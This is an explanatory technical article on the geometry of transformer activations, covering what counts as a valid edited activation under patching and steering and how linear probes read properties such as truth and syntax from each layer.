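# Geometry and validity of intermediate representations across transformer layers

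## What are a transformer's intermediate representations, and where can they be recorded?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Each step along the way produces new vectors, which are the model's intermediate representations. They are also called activations, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably.

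Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions, and what the intermediate vectors encode is a by-product that nobody chooses. Anyone who wants to know how a model arrives at an output therefore has to record these vectors, measure them and often edit them to see what changes. Their geometry is the shape that many of them form together, including how long they are, how many directions they fill, and whether they cluster or curve. A vector is valid if the model could have reached it on real text, which is mostly in question after an edit.

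### One layer, step by step

At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a row from a learned table with one row per vocabulary item. A layer normally has two sublayers, an attention block and then an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), and each of them computes a vector and adds it to the stream. Write xᵢ for the stream at position i before the layer, mᵢ for the stream between the two sublayers and yᵢ for the stream after the layer. Then

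mᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(Norm(x₁), …, Norm(xᵢ))

yᵢ = mᵢ + MLP(Norm(mᵢ))

Norm is a rescaling step. Here it rescales the copy that a sublayer receives and leaves the running sum unchanged. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement, called pre-norm, as the convention in modern decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right. The original transformer instead normalised after each addition (post-norm), which rescales the running sum itself at every step. A "state after layer 6" is therefore a somewhat different object in the two designs. Models normally carry one residual stream, though a few recent ones carry several side by side.

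Information passes between positions only through attention. Each attention block consists of several heads. For position i, a head computes a query vector from that position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position up to and including i. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. The attention output is the sum of the heads' results.

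The MLP handles one position at a time. An input matrix turns the normalised stream into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and an output matrix maps the list back to the width of the stream. The numbers after the nonlinearity are the hidden units, or neurons. If nᵤ is the activation of neuron u and wᵤ its fixed output vector, then

MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

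So a neuron always moves the residual stream along the same line, and only the amount varies with the text. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret a neuron as a context-gated steering vector. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, each hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through the nonlinearity. The activation can therefore be strongly negative, which moves the stream in the direction of −wᵤ.

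### The recording sites

| Site | Vector | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | xᵢ | The embedding plus everything that earlier layers added |
| Attention output | mᵢ − xᵢ | This layer's attention contribution alone, drawn from position i and earlier positions |
| Between the sublayers | mᵢ | The running total including attention, without the MLP's contribution |
| MLP hidden units | n₁, n₂, … | One number per neuron, in a separate and usually larger space |
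| MLP output | yᵢ − mᵢ | The MLP's contribution alone |
| After the layer | yᵢ | The new running total, identical to the next layer's xᵢ |

Three of these vectors are running totals and two are increments, and a measurement on a total does not carry over to an increment. Each total contains the previous one, so successive totals share most of their content even if successive increments have nothing in common. Queries, keys, values, attention weights and the normalised copies of x and m can also be recorded.

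Software labels identify where activations were recorded more exactly than most prose, in which "layer 8 activations" could mean any row of the table. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features that researchers have extracted from models, lists one set for the small GPT-2 model under "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", which means the residual stream before layer 8, counting from zero.

Each site also produces a separate vector at every token position, so the dataset depends on which positions are kept. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) used a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At a single site, keeping every position in such a batch gives 131,072 vectors, while keeping only the last token of each sequence gives 128. The last-token vectors draw on a whole passage. The full set also includes vectors at commas, word fragments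 and opening tokens that have almost no context, and its vectors are far from independent because neighbouring positions share nearly all of their text. An average or dimension count computed on one set may well not hold for the other.

In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. At every layer, the vector at "bank" is therefore the same in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England". Only the states at later tokens can reflect which kind of bank is meant. Likewise, editing the state at one position can change the states at all later positions, from the next attention block onward, but not at earlier ones.

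### What a sublayer receives

Most current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. For a vector v with d coordinates,

RMS(v) = √((v₁² + … + v_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(v) = γ ⊙ v / RMS(v)

where γ is a learned gain for each coordinate and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation, and usually adds a learned offset at the end. In Zhang and Sennrich's tests on translation, image and question-answering models, dropping the mean subtraction cost nothing noticeable in quality and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent.

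A stream with two coordinates shows the effect. If the gains are 1 and the stream starts at (1, 0), attention might add (0, 1), which gives (1, 1), and the MLP might then add (−0.5, 0.5), which gives (0.5, 1.5). The root mean square of this vector is √((0.25 + 2.25)/2) ≈ 1.118, so the next sublayer receives the vector divided by 1.118, or about (0.45, 1.34). If the stream were doubled to (1, 3), its root mean square would also double, to about 2.236, and the next sublayer would receive the same input. The same holds for any positive factor and any number of coordinates, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that real code adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

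Length still has an effect when the next sublayer's output is added to the stream. If that output is (1, 0), the short vector moves to (1.5, 1.5) and turns by about 27 degrees, whereas the doubled one moves to (2, 3) and turns by only about 15. A longer vector is harder to redirect, which matters because the stream's length tends to grow with depth in pre-norm models.

Guda (2026) found that residual-stream states lie in a thin shell, meaning that they have similar lengths and differ mostly in direction. High-dimensional geometry leads us to expect such a shell anyway. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) built language models whose residual stream keeps exactly the same length through all layers. At 24 and 36 layers, these models reached lower losses than ordinary pre-norm models. The result comes from small, purpose-built models trained on about 6.5 billion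 tokens, but it suggests that a model can work using direction alone.

### Manifolds, tangents and Jacobians

Before applying the gain, RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere of radius √d, as Zhang and colleagues show. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one more dimension. (The two-coordinate example uses RMSNorm because LayerNorm would leave only two possible outputs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1).) The gains learned in training then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid.

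A sphere is the simplest curved manifold, where a manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space from close up. In the plane of the example, the normalised vectors form a circle of radius √2. Each point on the circle has two coordinates, but its angle is enough to locate it, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. The tangent space at a point contains the directions that run along the manifold there, and the normal space contains the directions perpendicular to the manifold. At (0.45, 1.34), the vector (−1.34, 0.45) is tangent to the circle, and the normal direction points straight out from the centre. In general, a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space has k independent tangent directions and d − k independent normal directions at each point. Many researchers suppose that a model's activations lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions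 than the stream has coordinates. They have no formula for this manifold, as they do for the sphere, so they have to estimate it from samples.

The Jacobian measures what a small change does. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another: each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate. Take the normalisation step at (0.5, 1.5). A push of 0.1 along the vector itself leaves the output where it was, and a push of 0.1 at right angles moves it by about 0.089. So even this one step is blind in one direction and sensitive in another. For a whole model, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the Jacobian

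∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

which relates the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t to the final-layer stream at the same position or a later one. It holds exactly only for infinitesimal changes. Large edits can behave quite differently.

### Reading and editing the stream

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues point out that because the final stream is a sum, the scores also split into a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each attention head and MLP. Their derivation omits normalisation, but the split still works with normalisation if one holds the final rescaling factor fixed.

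According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sparse sum of concept directions, with only a few concepts active at a time. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (or neurons) by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to each other. These three directions interfere, so a concept with strength 1 also registers as −0.5 on each of the other two. Representing more concepts may be worth this interference when few of them are active together.

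A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network trained to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its strength. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity. The Neuronpedia entry mentioned above has 24,576 features, 32 times the stream's 768 coordinates.

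Activation patching takes all or part of a vector from one run of the model and inserts it at the corresponding site in another run, which then continues. If the output changes, the inserted part matters to the output. The patch can be narrow. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swaps an activation's coordinates along two chosen directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Steering usually adds a vector to the activation h, giving h + αv, where v represents a concept or behaviour and α sets the strength. Both operations may create states that the unedited model would never produce.

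### Which axes mean something

In principle, a single coordinate of the residual stream need not represent anything in particular, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. Suppose the same rotation is applied to every embedding and to the output of every sublayer, and every matrix that takes its input from the stream first undoes it. The sublayers then compute exactly what they did before, but each coordinate of the stream now holds a mixture of the old ones. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for models with RMSNorm. Rotation leaves vector lengths unchanged, so it is compatible with the normalisation once the gains have been moved into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm does single out one direction, the one with all coordinates equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*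 (2026) notes, but the weights can absorb the mean subtraction too.

This also works in practice. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated every relevant matrix of a 200-million-parameter model, which changed its test loss by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run large models with 4-bit numbers.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if unequal gains are left in place, the only rotations and reflections still available are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. This stricter result is compatible with the previous one, which allows the weights to be rewritten without changing what the model can compute. Trained models also have a few unusually large coordinates, which *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus) traces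 to the optimiser. For geometry, the safe choice is to use quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as lengths, angles and dimension counts.

MLP hidden units, by contrast, cannot be rotated freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and its result therefore depends on the axes. For example, ReLU, a common choice, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

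Preferred axes make it possible for single neurons to be meaningful, but researchers disagree about whether they are. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and car fronts in one image model. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition and used sparse autoencoders to address it. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a misdiagnosis and estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them, and finds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

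Sparsity is easier to test than meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same loss budget to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is still a lot to read. The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on where one sets the threshold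 for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

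## What does it mean for an intermediate representation to be valid?

Researchers often use "off-manifold", "out-of-distribution" and "unnatural" interchangeably to describe edited activations they distrust. These terms can mean at least four different things, and an activation may be valid in one sense but not in another.

| Sense of "valid" | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Some input makes the unedited model produce exactly this vector at this site | Search for the input |
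| Typical | The vector is likely under the distribution of natural activations | Estimate the distribution from recorded activations and score the vector |
| Geometric | The vector lies on or near a surface fitted to natural activations | Measure its distance from the surface |
| Functional | Later layers process the vector as they process natural states | Run the later layers from it and compare their response |

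### Typical states and the trouble with averages

A common score for typicality is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. If natural activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A step of a given size adds much more to D in a direction where natural activations hardly vary than in one where they vary widely.

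Suppose natural states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is (0, 0), each coordinate has variance 1/2, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so D(x) is √2 times the length of x. Every natural state scores about 1.41. The centre scores 0, the best possible score, even though every natural state is at distance 1 from it. The score depends only on the mean and covariance, so it can't distinguish the ring from a filled-in cloud with the same mean and covariance.

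One fix is to treat very low scores as suspicious too. This makes sense in high dimensions even for Gaussian data, because with 768 coordinates nearly all samples have D close to √768 ≈ 27.7 and practically none fall near the mean. But it still misses some unnatural states. If natural states occupied only the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the mean and covariance would be the same as for the circle. The point (0.71, 0.71) would then score 1.41, the same as the natural states, although the nearest one is 0.77 away. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded activation detects both kinds of unnatural state, but it needs a lot of data when the space has many dimensions. Learning the density of natural states is a more ambitious alternative.

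The circle example shows a problem with mean ablation, in which an experimenter replaces an activation with its average over many inputs to remove the information it carries. The mean can be far from every natural state even though its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the lowest possible. If all natural states have length R and their mean has length m, the root-mean-square distance from the mean to a natural state is √(R² − m²), and no natural state is closer than R − m. With R = 100 and m = 60, these distances are 80 and 40. Guda found that residual-stream states have similar lengths, so an average over varied text will tend to fall inside the shell they occupy. The next normalisation step restores the length but leaves the direction unchanged, and the direction of a very short mean is close to arbitrary. For example, (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are close together but normalise to opposite points.

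The output may therefore change after mean ablation because the ablation removed information the model uses, or because the later layers received a vector unlike any they normally process. Averaging over similar inputs makes the second cause less likely, since the mean lies closer to real activations. On the unit circle, for example, the mean of a 60-degree arc lies only 0.045 inside the curve. Inserting the activation from another real input avoids the problem for that vector, although its combination with the surrounding context may still be new.

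### Reachable states

Reachability is the strictest sense of validity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the central result, that in a decoder-only transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. In other words, the map from prompts to these states is almost surely injective. The theorem covers only vectors that text produces, and a finite vocabulary and context window allow only finitely many of those. It can therefore hold even though parts of the transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors. RMSNorm, for example, discards a vector's length. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing transformers as invertible when their inputs are restricted to language but not on arbitrary vectors.

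The proof treats the weights θ as the variable. For prompts s and s′ with last-token states r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ), let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The proof assumes that every component is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Softmax and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, both satisfy this. Then h is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the two prompts. In the second case, random initialisation has probability zero of landing where h is zero. They then show that a gradient descent step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training preserves injectivity for any finite number of steps. One can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

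The theorem puts no lower limit on how close two states may come, so the paper also tests trained models for collisions. It compares the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from four datasets, about 5 billion pairs, and counts any pair closer than 10⁻⁶ as a collision. There were none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. A harsher test appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. It found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B.

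Injectivity also makes it possible to recover the prompt. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at every position of one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until the recomputed state matches the recorded one, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds, compared with about 3,900 seconds when trying tokens in random order. Ten percent of these prompts were random token strings, which also produce reachable states, so a reachable state need not be a typical one.

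We can know that each reachable state comes from only one prompt without knowing which vectors are reachable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, extended the argument to steering. They proved that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's natural state, whether the steering vector is random or the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's state at one position, but the two runs would almost surely differ at the next token. They also ran SIPIT on three chat models of about a billion parameters or fewer, with steering vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. SIPIT recovered the prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on every steered run.

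This is only weak evidence against steering, because adding a random vector of length 0.000001 would also make the state unreachable, although no later layer would respond to it noticeably. Nearly every edit, harmless or not, makes a state unreachable, so it is more useful to measure the distance to the nearest reachable state. Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of near matches to future work, but their inversion runs give some indication of this distance. The steered states were well away from the state that any candidate token would have produced, and the nearest candidates usually spelled out the original prompt, even under strong steering. Steering thus seems mostly to have moved the state into a gap between reachable states, near where it started. But SIPIT compares candidate tokens at only one position at a time, so a quite different prompt might produce a closer state.

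### Surfaces fitted to activations

Whether a state is valid in the geometric sense can depend on which surface is fitted to the natural states. The centre of the circle of natural states lies exactly on a fitted plane but at distance 1 from a fitted circle. If there is no limit on curvature, a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the claim that "the activations lie on a manifold" is testable only if it limits the manifold's dimension and curvature.

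Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested a claim of this kind on the embedding table, before any layer has acted. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a k-dimensional manifold this count grows roughly as rᵏ, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 4 on a surface and by 8 in a solid. The slope of log count against log radius is therefore the dimension, and a significant change of slope at small radii is evidence against a gently curved manifold. They also tested for a looser structure, the fiber bundle, which resembles a thick cable, three-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away. In a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

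| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle (smaller / larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, but the smallest p-values, corrected for multiple testing, are 3 × 10⁻⁷ or lower, and one genuine exception is enough to refute a claim about the whole table. Failing to reject the hypothesis for the remaining tokens is not evidence for it. A connected manifold also has the same dimension everywhere, whereas the estimated dimensions vary widely within a model. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 9 to 220.

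The test cannot identify what the embeddings form instead. They might lie on a union of manifolds, which consists of separate pieces with different dimensions. Or they could form a stratified space, in which such pieces are joined, like a disc with a wire attached to its rim. Each piece is an ordinary manifold away from the joint, but no single dimension fits at the joint itself. Robinson and colleagues pointed to the tokens ":" and "ly" as possible examples of such irregular points, because they seem to sit where the space narrows to a pinch in a projection of part of Mistral's table. A single manifold with very sharp curvature also remains possible, since they chose the range of radii by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

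The results above concern embeddings, and contextual states may differ. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) proposes that states from the first layer onward lie on a smooth manifold, and reports curvature measurements consistent with this in six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok treats this result and the one on embeddings as complementary. Both can hold, although Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions irregularities in the embeddings carry through to a typical transformer's output.

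A surface that fits the data well may still include regions that the model's activations never reach. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, found that no activations from natural text fall between neighbouring days on a fitted weekday ring, and that later layers are unusually sensitive there. Points in these gaps are geometrically valid but fail the other tests.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

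Functional validity depends on what the later layers do with a state. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) describes the basic experiment. The experiment takes the last-token residual stream early in GPT-2 Small, on ten-token pieces of web text, and rotates this vector towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how far the model's output probabilities move. The output barely changes until about 40 degrees if the rotation starts from a real activation, but it changes immediately if the rotation starts from a random vector drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

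So vectors that match natural activations in mean and covariance can still behave differently. The plateau also shows how permissive a functional test can be. Rotating a vector by 40 degrees moves it by 68 percent of its length but barely changes the prediction.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They recorded the states A and B after the first layer on two prompts, inserted A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer state moved. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in", the curve was flat, rose steeply, then flattened again, as if the path had crossed a single border between two stable regions. For a pair ending "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight,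 and they concluded that both states probably lie in one region. This second inference is less secure because they divided each curve by its total change, so a straight line shows that the rate of change is constant but not whether that rate is small.

Among OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger models in each family showed a steeper jump across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages. The jump also grew steeper during training. Randomly initialised models gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

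Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, studied the effect in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the border between them. The plateaus disappeared when they froze every MLP output at its average over the interpolation path, but freezing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. A frozen average may be an unnatural state, but the attention result partly controls for that. A version of the model without LayerNorm had nearly identical plateaus. The norms of the MLPs' Jacobians were low on the plateaus and peaked at the border, so natural states tend to be where small changes have little effect.

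However, low sensitivity alone does not identify a natural state. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) chose activations, drew circles of vectors that included them, and ran these vectors through blocks of layers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations also lay in regions of low sensitivity, and sensitivity at the vector itself did not distinguish them from natural ones. Heimersheim and Mendel found otherwise in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because they measured the effect on the output after the vectors had passed through nearly the whole model.

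Two other measurements did separate natural states from synthetic ones. The first is growth: natural states usually grow in length as they pass through a block, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. At the best layer of each model, a threshold on growth gave an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural state scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. The second is sensitivity along a circle through two states. A ridge of high sensitivity separates two natural states, whereas two synthetic states generally share one basin. The height of the ridge distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUROC of at least 0.938. The difference in growth fades over later layers, so an edit can be functionally invalid at the layer where it is made and nearly normal several layers later.

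### Error correction and other explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because, under superposition, the interference between features would grow from layer to layer unless something suppressed it. If about 100 of 20,000 features are active, a random push spreads over thousands of features and changes each one slightly, so a threshold in the MLPs can remove all the changes. A push along a single feature's direction is concentrated on that feature, so it crosses the threshold at a smaller size.

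This account predicts that a pure feature direction should have more effect than an equally large mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction by modelling the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ)

where f₁ and f₂ are candidate feature directions, w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities, and F converts the sum into the observed response. To estimate p, they rotated early activations towards each direction and towards mixtures of the two, and noted the angle at which the response crossed a threshold. With p = 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. With p above 2, they are less effective.

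In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions obtained by contrasting matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Random directions and differences between unrelated activations both gave 2.02. The contrast directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. The effect is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, the sine of the angle at which the plateau ends is larger for an even mixture than for either alone by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), an increase of about 5 percent for p = 2.3. If each feature had a fully independent threshold, the increase would be 41 percent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidate directions match the true features imperfectly, which would pull p towards 2. In a toy network with known features, they measured p values of 3 to 3.4, and tilting the directions away from the true features lowered p.

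Plateaus could have other causes. Training may favour broad regions of robustness whether or not the model uses superposition. Layers may push states back towards a curved manifold, which would not require fixed feature directions. Shinkle and Heimersheim also note that image classifiers become most sensitive near the boundaries between classes, and a language model may likewise stretch the space between contexts that call for different predictions. Heimersheim and Mendel allow that GPT-2 may just behave oddly on vectors that don't arise in normal use. A value of p above 2 is evidence that the model treats certain directions specially, but it does not establish that this causes the plateaus. It also does not identify features reliably. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p, their preliminary runs found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

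## What can trained classifiers read from each layer?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as its language or whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Choose a site and a token position. They take the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement, because only the last position has access to the whole text.
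2. Collect labelled activations. They run statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model and store one vector for each, with the label 1 for true and 0 for false.
3. Fit a probe to part of the data.
4. Test it on the rest.
5. Repeat at every layer, with a new probe each time.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property is normally a logistic regression. For an activation h it computes

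p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and the bias b to make the correct labels most probable. The probe's answer flips where w·h + b = 0, a flat boundary perpendicular to w, so Poulis and colleagues call w the truth direction. They subtract the mean activation first and leave out b. They score the probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

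A probe's test data must be separate from its training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) probe for the language of maths problems translated into eleven languages, and they keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. Choosing a layer also needs care, because the highest of 32 test scores, one per layer, is partly luck. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn.

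### The first layer profiles

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed along the network. In ResNet-50, whose blocks add their outputs to a running total much as a transformer's do, the probe's error in naming the object fell from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the last, with one tiny rise on the way. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they can't contain more information about the image. The information only becomes easier to separate with a flat boundary. (In a transformer, a single position can also gain information from other tokens.)

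A probe's error can fall from layer to layer even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw it fall from 8 to 2 percent across layers that still had their random initial weights.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, brought layer profiles to a transformer. BERT reads the text on both sides of each token, unlike the decoder-only models described so far. For each of eight labelling tasks they trained a series of probes, the first with access to the embeddings only, the next to the embeddings and layer 1, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement when layer ℓ becomes available, the average depth at which the probes solve the task is

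Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over layers 1 and up

In the 24-layer BERT, probes identified parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order holds on average, but individual sentences depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "toronto" as a city and switched to the sports team only after the semantic role was clear. The measure also leaves out what the probes got right from the embeddings alone, before the first layer, including 89 percent of part-of-speech tags.

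Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees instead of single labels. In such a tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" stands right next to it. Their structural probe is a matrix B that defines a distance between the activations of words i and j:

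d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B until these distances match the number of links between each pair of words in sentences that people have parsed. The predicted tree is then the one that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, reports that squared distance worked considerably better than plain distance. A word with three neighbours in the parse tree illustrates a likely reason. Each neighbour is one link from the word and two links from the other neighbours. With plain distances, any two neighbours would have to lie on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three. Squared distances can match the tree exactly if the neighbours lie one unit from the word in perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two of them is then 2.

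Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older recurrent network, but not for baselines such as word vectors without context. Two 2026 papers, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, fit the same probe at every layer of language models, with B mapping to 64 dimensions.

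### Where current models are most readable

The layer at which a probe can tell whether a statement is true depends on what the model must do to check the statement. Poulis and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. Probes for arithmetic and for statements that require counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names) became accurate much later. When the list had only two cities, accuracy across layers resembled that for simple facts, probably because the model can check two facts without counting.

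*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes detect hallucinated answers best at layers between 40 and 90 percent of the way through Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, a small MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of about 0.914 near block 14. On an easier synthetic benchmark, probes at several late blocks scored 1.000, so the choice of a single best layer was arbitrary.

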